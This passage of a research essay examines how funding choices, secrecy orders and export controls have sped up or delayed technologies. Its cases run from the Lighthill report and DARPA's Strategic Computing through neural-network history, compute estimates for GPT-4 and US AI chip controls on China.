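- Geoffrey Hinton, a student of Longuet-Higgins who worked on neural networks, had trouble finding funding in Britain and went to California in 1978.

Robotics at Edinburgh lost the most. By Howe's account, the department resumed major work on assembly robots only after 1983, about ten years later, when the government's Alvey programme for information technology let it grow from four academic staff to fifteen. But Stanford, MIT and several Japanese companies went on building robots, so the worldwide delay was presumably much shorter. Lighthill told a colleague in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, but two reviewers had just recommended a significant upgrade of its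 staff and equipment.

It is more doubtful that the report hurt AI outside Britain. Bundy (2019), who joined Edinburgh in 1971, says in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* that Lighthill's report led to drastic cuts across the world. Haigh looked for signs of this in the membership of the AI group of the ACM, the main American computing society. The group had 1,241 members in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978, while the society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Membership measures interest in AI rather than funding, and Haigh accepts that the leading American laboratories may have suffered, but the group's growth makes it hard to believe that the field shrank.

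### The Fifth Generation

Lam credits the recovery of British AI in the early 1980s mainly to Japan. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that reason. Engineers would write programs as facts and logical rules, in languages descended from Prolog, and many parallel processors would search for the conclusions. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The dollar figure assumes about ¥130 to the dollar. At the 1982 exchange rate, the total would have been a little over $200 million.

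The project delivered its hardware, building five models of parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's computing society, calls the result the world's fastest computer of its type. However, few other machines of that type existed, and hardly anyone wanted one because ordinary computers were improving so fast. On Nordhaus's figures for the decade after 1985, a specialised machine that was ten times better value than its rivals would have lost that lead in about three years.

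Critics complained that Japan's Fifth Generation project produced nothing commercial. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that its goal was basic research for the international community and never Japanese competitiveness. This is hard to reconcile with Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, which considers the plan itself the most valuable part. The organisers had developed that plan with leading experts and distributed it especially to Japanese industry. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the technical work, above all the large gains from using many processors at once.

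Without Japan's Fifth Generation project, parallel computing and AI would probably not have come much later. Its hundred engineers were a tiny part of the Japanese computer industry, and its logic machines had almost no successors. The project had a larger effect on other governments. British and American officials feared that Japan would overtake them, and both countries announced programmes in 1983. The Japanese project had itself drawn heavily on Edinburgh's Prolog, which Warren developed while British AI was supposedly frozen.

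### Strategic Computing

DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, published in October 1983, promised "a new generation of 'machine intelligence technology.'" The programme lasted ten years and cost about a billion dollars. According to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, DARPA paid for new computer designs and faster chips, and promised the Army self-driving vehicles, the Air Force an assistant for pilots and the Navy software for managing battles.

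Two DARPA officials wanted different things from the Strategic Computing programme. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office and had helped design the internet's basic protocols, wanted to build up general technology and see what it made possible. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, the standard history, say he conceived the programme "as a source of patronage for his professional family". Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would pay only for things it could picture. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how Cooper used the military applications to sell the programme, although Kahn thought it foolish to promise specific products from uncertain research.

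Roland and Shiman conclude that DARPA's Strategic Computing programme produced some technical successes but never machine intelligence, and that DARPA never made its parts fit together. The vehicle project, for example, needed vision software, which needed a faster computer that was still in development when the vehicle team had to give its demonstration. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, cut the AI work sharply because he thought the agency should back technologies that were already gaining momentum. By 1993 the programme had gradually given way to a new one for high-performance computing.

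Much of the research continued under other names. Speech recognition improved steadily. Carnegie Mellon's self-driving van, Navlab, remained useful for years, and in the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a student there, trained a small neural network to steer it.

*ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, suggests that DARPA faced bottlenecks no budget could have removed, because "the time was not yet ripe for many goals". Another reviewer, Bowen, asks in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* what would have happened if the billion dollars had gone to networking, since Tim Berners-Lee was developing the web at the time with virtually no financial support. Like Fogel, Bowen considers the next best alternative, but the example is weak because DARPA had already paid for the network that the web ran on, and the web arrived without the extra billion.

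### Neural networks

Neural networks are the hardest case, and now the most important one. A neural network is made of simple units whose connections a computer adjusts until the network gives the right answers. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early version, the perceptron, with money from the US Navy. ARPA's favoured laboratories mostly worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write down explicit rules. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, which proved that simple perceptrons could not do certain tasks, such as telling whether a figure is all one piece. Research on networks declined, and for years people said the book had killed it.

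The sociologist Mikel Olazaran examined this story in 1996 and called it the "official history". In this account, Minsky and Papert had shown that progress on neural networks was impossible and that researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran argues that the account took hold because symbolic AI was becoming an established field, with its own money and authority, and needed to justify its position. The mathematics left plenty of room for disagreement at the time, because the proofs covered networks with one layer of adjustable connections. For deeper networks, Minsky and Papert offered only the guess that they would be "sterile". Researchers rewrote the history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

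If Olazaran is right, the field might have kept more of its people had the money gone elsewhere. The decline also had causes other than *Perceptrons*. Charles Rosen's group in California, one of the main builders of neural machines, had switched to an ARPA-funded robot by 1966, three years before the book came out. Rosenblatt died in 1971, and nobody had a good way to train deeper networks.

Work on neural networks never stopped completely. It survived on small and scattered money:

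- In Finland, Teuvo Kohonen developed networks that store and recall patterns, and the national research academy paid him for much of his career.
- In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima designed a layered network for recognising shapes while working for NHK, the public broadcaster, and published it in 1980.
- In the United States, the Navy's research office and a private charity, the System Development Foundation, supported the group in San Diego that Hinton joined.
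- In the late 1980s and the 1990s, AT&T paid Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs to build networks that read handwritten postcodes and cheques.
- From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research gave Hinton's network of researchers a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

All these sums were tiny beside the cost of Strategic Computing. The later breakthroughs came out of this line of work.

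The breakthroughs also needed hardware that was developed for video games rather than for an AI programme. Graphics chips calculate the colour of millions of points on a screen many times a second by doing thousands of simple sums in parallel, and training a neural network takes the same kind of arithmetic. In 2007 Nvidia, which made its money from gamers, released software that let programmers use its chips for other purposes. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs with two of Nvidia's gaming cards, which cost about $500 each. The network won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field switched to neural networks.

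James Clark developed an important early graphics chip at Stanford with DARPA funding before he founded Silicon Graphics in 1982. But over the next three decades, the customers who paid for improvements in graphics hardware were mostly film studios, engineers and, later, gamers.

### Did neglect cost decades?

People who think ARPA funding would have sped up neural network research can point to the history of backpropagation, the standard way to train deep networks. It works backwards from a network's error to find how much each connection contributed, then adjusts the connections. Paul Werbos described the idea in a Harvard thesis in 1974, but almost nobody noticed. At least three others found it independently in the early to mid-1980s, after a few more people had returned to the subject, and David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. The wait was probably long because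 so few people were looking for a training method. With ARPA's support, networks might have had a working one ten years earlier.

The reply is that the method would have had little hardware to run on. In 1985 the fastest supercomputer, the Cray-2, could do at most about 1.9 billion operations a second. The two gaming cards used to train the 2012 network could do about 3.2 trillion and took five or six days, so the Cray-2 would have needed about 25 years. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an online essay, argues that special hardware would not have solved this. Early computers got by with little silicon because they reused one small calculating circuit, while a neural network needs thousands of them working side by side, which nobody could have afforded. Lam mentions that Intel was already selling a neural-network chip in 1990, but it never found a large market.

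Earlier state programmes also lacked the training images. In 2009, Fei-Fei Li's team published ImageNet, the dataset used to train AlexNet in 2012, after searching the web for images people had posted.

The hardware argument seems stronger for the 2012 result. Programmable graphics chips had existed for five years and the photographs for three, and a Swiss laboratory won smaller image contests with gaming cards in 2011. A larger and better-funded field might have reached the result two or three years sooner, but probably not twenty. Neglect could have delayed simpler applications much longer. Reading cheques, for example, needed far less compute and might otherwise have been possible in the early 1980s.

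This estimate assumes that a larger field would have needed as much compute as the actual one did. More researchers might have found methods that needed less, and others have since explored this possibility by running modern methods on old machines. Commercial success in the 1980s might also have interested chip makers in neural networks sooner.

### Pushing before the inputs exist

DARPA tried to develop self-driving vehicles in the 1980s, under its Strategic Computing programme, and again in the 2000s. The first vehicles drove slowly along roads and never reached the Army. In 2004 the agency offered a prize for a vehicle that could cross a desert, and every entrant failed. In 2005, when the prize was $2 million, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. If the cost of calculation fell at Nordhaus's average post-war rate, it dropped about 8,000-fold between the two efforts. Laser scanners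 and satellite navigation had also become available. Strategic Computing could not have bought these advances with any budget Congress would have approved. The first effort trained some of the people who worked on the second, so it probably brought the 2005 result forward somewhat, but by far less than twenty years.

Premature government funding can also do harm. In his next column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh blames state money for inflating a bubble in the 1980s around expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules of thumb. When the bubble burst, AI went into a slump that lasted two decades. Haigh thinks this was the real AI winter, and it followed a boom in state spending, unlike the supposed winter of the 1970s. Neural networks may have been short of money in the 1990s partly because sponsors remembered the broken promises of expert systems, a rival approach.

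Today's AI companies have the hardware, data and customers that their predecessors lacked, so Strategic Computing is a poor guide to what a national AI project would do now. The few historical cases also have little in common. Lighthill's report took 39 days, while Japan and DARPA spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, on different technologies and for different reasons. Nor were the cases independent, since fear of Japan's programme helped to start the British and American ones. No government funded neural networks in the 1970s at anything like ARPA's scale, so no country's results can show how much sooner they might have worked with such funding.

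## Re-running old AI research with today's methods

Some neural-network experiments from the 1980s are small enough to repeat, which allows a kind of control that archives and price records don't. A researcher can keep the old data and roughly the old amount of computing, change only the method, and measure how much the result improves.

### The 1989 digit reader

In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from postcodes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits, or 5 percent.

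Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt the network in a 2022 blog post, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. His laptop trained it in 90 seconds. LeCun's images seem to have disappeared, so Karpathy shrank pictures from a later collection to the same size. His copy misread 82 digits. He then added newer methods, keeping each change as he made the next:

| Change | Passes through the training images | Test digits misread |
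|---|---|---|
| The 1989 method, rebuilt | 23 | 82 |
| A scoring rule designed for choosing between categories | 23 | 87 |
| A newer procedure for adjusting the network | 23 | 72 |
| Extra copies of the images, shifted by up to a pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout (switching off random units during training) and a simpler response from each unit | 80 | 32 |

Errors fell by about 60 percent, although the network was no larger and took no longer to read a digit. Training needed almost four times as much calculation, which would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989.

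Karpathy also tried the 1989 method on 50,000 images, about seven times as many. That run needed 30 times as much computing as the original, or about three months on the Sun, and the network still misread 54 digits. The newer methods made fewer errors with only the original images and 12 days of computing. At the rate Nordhaus measured for 1985 to 1995, computing became 30 times cheaper in four to five years. So on this task, knowing the later methods was worth more than four years of hardware progress, at least if the extra computing was used for more images rather than a larger network. Combining the newer methods with the extra images reduced the errors to 24.

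Small differences in the table mean little. The rebuilt network made 20 fewer errors than the original using nominally the same method, while adding dropout removed only 11. Karpathy also seems to have judged each change by its effect on the test digits, which makes the final score look better than it should. Neither problem is large enough to explain a fall from 82 errors to 32.

The biggest improvement came from shifting the images. A researcher in 1989 could have thought of this without advanced theory, but would have needed more than a week of computing to see the benefit. Karpathy soon ran out of other improvements. A Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, did worse than the old design at this size, and he noted that many later inventions help only much larger networks. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer.

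### Gains that grow with scale

Language models allow a larger version of the same test. Researchers compare methods by their compute-equivalent gain, or how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Anson Ho and colleagues compared published models and estimated in 2024 that methods for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find those gains by experiment. They trained small Transformers on web text and put older components back one at a time. Most of the newer components saved less than a factor of two. They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an earlier design that reads text one word at a time. All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains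 gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. The total stayed under 100-fold even after adding other people's estimates for untested changes, such as better training text.

The rest of the explanation appeared when they varied the size of the networks. To reach an easy target, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. On their fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles each time its compute grows tenfold. Extending the curves to the typical compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives these gains:

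| Source | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times |
| Training on more text relative to the size of the model | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88 percent of the total, measured in logarithms. At 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny run by today's standards, methods improved only about 20-fold over the period. That is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement a decade of Moore's law would bring.

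The direction of this result is more certain than its size. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, objects that the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter in either direction gives a total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. They also had little published advice on how to train large LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the study as conclusive evidence that progress in methods has mostly favoured large models.

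Other experiments also find that some improvements help small models and others don't. For *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at two sizes. One group of improvements gave gains of up to 3.5 times at both sizes. Another group, which they expected to help only with more compute, made the smaller models worse and made little overall difference to the larger ones.

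Unlike the other two studies, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested training data directly. It combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ operations, better text gave a 12-fold gain and better designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about 15-fold, or an average of 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering of text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text as well. They also think the newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure.

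### What better funding could have found

If a method works at small scale, researchers can demonstrate it on the computers they already have. When nobody has found such a method, it is probably because too few people were looking, and funding more researchers could have led to its discovery sooner. A method that works well only at large scale looks unimpressive until someone can afford a large run, so hiring more people speeds up its discovery much less.

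The small-scale gains amount to fairly short shifts in the timeline. The compute behind notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so if developers had known all the changes in the last group above from the start, the 2.6-fold gain would have put them about eight months ahead. A 12-fold gain from better text would add another 21 months if it carried over fully to large models, which Patel and Han doubt. The 2.6-fold gain includes the mixture-of-experts design, in which each word activates only part of the network. This design may belong with the large-scale gains, because Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies in which its advantage keeps growing with compute.

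The Transformer doesn't fit the division neatly. Its advantage grows with scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that it did much better than the LSTM even in their smallest experiments. Its inventors also used little compute to develop it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute behind 36 innovations used in two leading open models. All the training runs reported in the 2017 Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, on a single machine with eight chips. About half of the 36 innovations took no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Barnett counted only published experiments, so the actual compute used, including on failed experiments, was higher.

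In 2012, twenty gaming cards like the two that trained AlexNet cost about $10,000. At full speed they could have repeated the Transformer paper's runs in about two weeks, though in practice it might have taken a month or two. A modestly funded laboratory could therefore have tested a Transformer then, five years before anyone did, but it lacked the idea. Attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, was not used in translation networks until 2014.

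If the 2017 team had missed the Transformer, rising compute would probably have limited the delay. Forethought points out that by 2026 even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, instead of 1,000 for a well-built one. When a method's advantage grows with compute, it becomes easier to notice over time, and researchers need less skill to see its value. A method whose gain is the same at every scale doesn't become easier to notice in this way, so it could stay hidden longer.

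### Could someone have trained GPT-4 in 2020?

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize and his colleagues infer from NVIDIA's revenue that the compute for a GPT-4-level model became affordable around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They don't show their calculation, but the result can be checked against public estimates.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The training lasted 90 to 100 days, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). That is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Chips in large runs work well below their rated speed. If they reached a third of it, which is a rough assumption, OpenAI needed chips with a combined rating of about 7.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

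Epoch AI also estimates the total computing power of NVIDIA's AI chips in use each quarter. The second column below divides GPT-4's compute requirement by that total. Developers in earlier years had worse methods, so they would have needed more compute to match GPT-4. The last column adjusts for this by assuming that methods improved by a factor of between 1.57 a year, as measured by Patel and Han, and 3 a year, as estimated by Ho.

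| Summer of | Share of NVIDIA's computing power for a run of GPT-4's size | Share for a model as good as GPT-4, with that year's methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 40% | more than all of it |
| 2019 | 17% | 64% to more than all of it |
| 2020 | 7% | 17% to 62% |
| 2021 | 3% | 4% to 8% |
| 2022 | 1% | 1% |

The 2020 date holds for a training run of GPT-4's size, if "available" means that a developer could have done it with less than a tenth of NVIDIA's chips. The claim, however, is about a model as capable as GPT-4. By the same standard, that became possible in 2021, so the gap before OpenAI did it was about one year, not two. These dates are approximate because estimating the number of chips from revenue requires guessing their prices. *AI and Compute*, which made a similar conversion, notes that it probably overcounted the chips in cloud data centres. But NVIDIA's total was growing 2.3-fold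 a year, so an error of a factor of two would move a date by only ten months.

Availability is the harder problem, because no single organisation in 2020 had 7 percent of NVIDIA's computing power sitting idle. That May, Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a machine with 10,000 chips. Training GPT-4 on it at the same efficiency would have taken about a year and a half. Finishing in three months would have required about 58,000 of those chips, which would have cost nearly $600 million at roughly $10,000 each. Few boards would have approved that spending before GPT-3, published the same month, showed how much language models improved with size.

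A buyer with more money could have started earlier. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* describes an Epoch AI simulation in which 2012 gaming cards could do a run of GPT-4's size at about ten times the cost of modern hardware. By the arithmetic above, that would have taken about 4.6 million cards, costing $2.3 billion before buildings and electricity. A rich government could have paid for this in 2012, but the result would have been an LSTM far worse than GPT-4.

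The stock of chips isn't fixed either. If a government had placed a large order in 2018, NVIDIA would have made more, and governments were in a good position to place one. Human Progress quotes Epoch AI's finding that industry owned about 40 percent of the AI supercomputing power in its data in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025.

Hardware therefore ruled out a GPT-4 in 2015 at any plausible price, but whether one appeared in 2021 or 2022 depended on how soon somebody was willing to pay for it. A state that had believed in large language models in 2019 could probably have had GPT-4 a year earlier, and perhaps sooner still if it had been willing to buy a large part of the world's supply of chips.

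### The hardware lottery

Barnett and colleagues assume that the best method appears once the hardware is ready. Sara Hooker, then at Google, named the opposing view in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the chips and software of the day, even if another idea is better. Progress then slows because good ideas that run badly on existing machines look like failures. She expected the problem to grow as chips became more specialised.

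The hardware lottery can also speed up progress. According to *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), hardware that suits one approach concentrates effort on it, as graphics chips did for deep learning in 2012. But chips built for Transformers may hold back rivals such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word.

The re-run experiments support part of Hooker's argument. When Karpathy moved his tiny 1989 network to a data-centre chip made for AI, it trained more slowly than on his laptop. A small network that learns from one image at a time gives such a chip too few calculations to run in parallel. Graphics chips were therefore an advantage only if people wanted large networks, and few did before 2012.

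Evidence on whether the Transformer succeeded through luck with hardware is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, which gives a method no credit for suiting a particular chip, and the Transformer still won. Its success was therefore not just luck with hardware, but the hardware also helped. Sanderson and colleagues explain that the Transformer processes all the words of a passage in parallel, while older designs like the LSTM must take them in order. On a graphics chip, this saves time beyond what the count of operations shows.

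Researchers also adapt their methods to the chips. Nine of the 36 innovations on Peter Barnett's list needed almost no computing to develop, and several of those nine rearrange the same arithmetic to run better on existing hardware. A design that becomes dominant early gets years of this work that its rivals don't, which is one reason nobody knows how well a carefully tuned LSTM would do today.

Building chips and software for a losing idea and seeing whether it then beats the Transformer would settle the matter, but nobody has done it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence hardware and should write algorithms for machines that are not yet common. A government could pay for such machines, but the ideas they support might still fail, as happened with Japan's Fifth Generation computers.

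### What hindsight adds

Karpathy knew which methods to try because 33 years of research had already identified them, and he could test a change in minutes. A researcher at Bell Labs in 1989 would have had to find the same few methods among many bad ideas, with each test taking three to twelve days on one workstation. Fifty tests would have taken between five months and more than a year and a half. Now that the useful methods are known, students can repeat the work as an exercise, using notebooks from Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023).

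Small tests can also mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A better-funded field would have had more good ideas but also more false leads, and would have needed money to tell them apart.

A re-run therefore shows how early a result was possible. The Transformer was possible by 2012 and was invented in 2017. Extra funding could have moved the invention to somewhere between those dates, but the experiments can't show where. That depends on how many people would have been looking and how likely each was to hit on the idea. The same uncertainty applies to independent inventors.

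## What bans, export controls and secrecy have delayed

Governments have also tried to hold technologies back by forbidding people to publish what they know, sell equipment, or use something that already works. The same measure can delay some people much more than others. For example, a secrecy order may hold up a small firm for years while the army uses the invention at once.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

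In July 1940 Congress gave the American Patent Office power to order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm national defence. An inventor under such an order could not disclose the idea, receive the patent or appeal. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 of these orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. In computing and communications, which included radar, the share reached between a quarter and a third.

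Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, compared patents kept secret for different lengths of time, because officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy and a simple comparison with open patents would have been misleading. On 30 November 1945 the government lifted nearly all the remaining secrecy orders at once, apart from those on nuclear energy. An invention filed in 1940 had by then been secret for up to five years, and one filed in the spring of 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared each group with other patents from the same field and year, so the difference between the groups reflects the extra years of secrecy. He ran the same comparison on about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy and let through, and found no such difference.

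For patent applications from 1940 and 1941, a secrecy order delayed the patent by about two and a half years, doubling the usual wait. Among firms without government research contracts, later patents were nearly 15 percent more likely to cite a secret invention from 1945 than one from 1940. The gap came from patents filed three to four years after the secret one and faded in later patents. Gross concludes that long secrecy removed a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people forget the original ones.

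Firms with wartime research contracts show no such effect. They could get permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, so those closest to the war effort lost least. Secrecy did keep some inventions off the civilian market for a while. New chemical terms from secret patents were almost absent from Du Pont's catalogues of 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they were about as common as other new terms. National Cash Register risked losing its British rights to one invention because an American order forbade it to pursue the patent application there.

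Small firms with many secret patent applications and no government customer were less likely to patent in the same field again, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Gross can't be sure whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. His citation counts also begin in 1947, when the Patent Office started printing references, so they exclude any earlier follow-on work.

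The orders probably kept the inventions out of public view. Words from secret patents, such as "radar" and "fission", became much more common in books and other patents as soon as the orders ended. But the military was also classifying its own work, and word counts can't show what German intelligence knew.

### Encryption for export

In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to gain legal control over such research and failed. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee warned that a talk by Hellman's Stanford group might break export law. The university consulted its lawyers, and the talk went ahead.

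Controlling products was easier. Until 1996 the government classed encryption as a munition and required a licence for each foreign sale. In 1992 it agreed to quickly approve programs with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A personal computer of the time could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month, and each extra bit doubles the work.

The rules weakened encryption inside the United States too. As Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain, a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to build two versions of a product. Many companies therefore sold weaker versions overseas or stayed out of foreign markets, according to Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*

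A fixed limit also becomes more restrictive as computers improve. By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of computing more than halved each year from 1985 to 1995. If that pace had continued, the month-long job of 1992 would have taken under an hour on a similarly priced machine ten years later. By 1998, when the government allowed 56-bit keys more freely, customers wanted 128-bit keys.

Diffie and Landau judge that the controls on encryption worked for forty of their fifty years. Barnett and colleagues list the restrictions of the 1990s among failed bans, because they collapsed within five years. Both descriptions are fair, but neither gives the length of the delay. For most of the forty years hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption, so there was little adoption to delay. The web created mass demand in the mid-1990s, and the government dropped most of the limits in January 2000, so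 the delay for ordinary users was probably no more than about five years. Diffie and Landau add that encryption is hard to add to a finished system and of little use until most people have it, so some of the delay would have happened anyway.

Foreign buyers had other sources of encryption. Computerwoche mentions a Finnish program that could replace American ones, and reports that in 1997 Sun Microsystems planned to sell a 128-bit product developed by a Moscow firm. Software was also hard to stop at the border. MIT Press printed the full code of Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program, in a typeface that computers could easily read, and the government did not challenge the book.

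### Machines Britain would not sell

Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by banning the emigration of skilled workers until 1825 and the export of machinery until 1843. Juhász and Steinwender (2023), in *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence*, describe how France got round both bans. French spies and entrepreneurs acquired machines, officials had technical books translated, and the revolutionary government sometimes paid British mechanics who had come over illegally.

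In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) used British Board of Trade records and found that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce. He cites a letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools in the 1810s. American customs officers asked Mearbeck how he had left England without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line of satirical verse excusing false oaths, and the officers laughed and wrote it down.

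The ban made little difference to some American mills. Garmon recounts that Henry Wansey, an English cloth manufacturer, visited one of them in 1794 and saw looms with a type of shuttle he had only recently introduced in his own factory. The American mill's workers had also built improved versions of Richard Arkwright's spinning machines from models brought from Britain.

France was further behind, although it had the machines. Its cotton industry had been about as large as Britain's, and spinning machines were cheap, but few French firms had adopted them by the start of the Napoleonic Wars. Juhász and Steinwender stress that running the machines took practical knowledge that nobody could learn from a blueprint, so the ban on emigration may have mattered more than the ban on exports. Competition from British yarn also made it hard for French spinners to start. The wars then cut off much of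 that yarn, and the French regions with the most spinning capacity at the end of the wars were still more productive thirty years later. Napoleon's blockade of British trade seems to have helped French industry more than Britain's export ban hurt it.

The bans could also push trades abroad once enforcement weakened. *The emigration of British lacemakers to continental Europe (1816–1860s)* (Bensimon, 2019) describes how hundreds of lacemakers from the English Midlands took their technique to northern France, where they could sell lace without paying French duties.

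### Computers for the Soviet bloc

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated export rules through a committee known as COCOM, which restricted the sale of advanced computers to communist countries for four decades. The Soviet Union's copies of IBM's System/360 appeared in the early 1970s, at least six years after IBM announced the original.

That gap is a poor measure of the controls' effect, because unreliable parts and rival ministries would have slowed the Soviet industry even with free trade. Smuggling also weakened the controls. In 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of an American VAX computer on their way to the Soviet Union, and other shipments presumably got through.

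An export control can also lead a country to build its own industry, though not always a strong one. In the 1960s the United States refused to let France buy its most powerful computers for nuclear weapons work. The French government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, which created a national computer company. Ten years later that company merged with the French business of the American firm Honeywell.

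### AI chips for China

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department barred sales to China of the fastest AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. The rule restricted Chinese developers but not American ones, so it is the closest thing to a natural experiment on AI itself. The experiment is imperfect because the US government acted partly in response to China's progress, and because OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks later, which changed the demand for chips everywhere.

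The government has rewritten the rules several times:

- October 2022: The limits applied to chips that combined fast calculation with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did AI arithmetic at full speed but exchanged data more slowly.
- October 2023: New limits covered those two chips as well. Nvidia designed the much slower H20 for China.
- December 2024: The government added the fast memory that AI chips need, and more chip-making equipment.
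- April 2025: It required a licence for the H20. In the summer it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue.
- December 2025: President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 for a 25 percent cut. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case.

For the first year, the rules hardly restricted computing power, and Chinese companies had time to stockpile chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips and released it in December 2024. Its engineers reserved part of each chip to manage the slow links between chips. This resembles the learning by necessity that Ilzetzki found in wartime aircraft plants. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers with more chips could use them too.

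China also gained access to chips by other routes. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies also legally rented computing power in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have capped chip sales to many such countries, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply.

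In Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in March 2025 and China about 15 percent. The data cover only a minority of machines, and Chinese owners disclose less. Epoch AI also found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American models in ability by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

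China might have trailed even without the controls, so the seven-month gap doesn't measure their effect. A rough estimate of that effect starts from Nvidia's statement in 2023 that China and a few other restricted countries had been providing 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. If China would have had that share of the world's AI computing power in 2025 instead of 15 percent, its developers would have had 1.3 to 1.7 times as much. The compute behind notable models grows about fourfold a year, so the difference equals roughly two and a half to four and a half months of growth.

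This estimate could be too low, because computing power spread over weaker chips is harder to use for one large training run, or too high, if the data miss many Chinese machines. A chip shortage may also limit how many people can use a model more than it limits the model's quality, and comparing the best models would not show that.

Other evidence besides this arithmetic supports the case that the controls delayed China. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. The Netherlands has never let ASML, a Dutch company, sell China the machines that print the finest chip patterns. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

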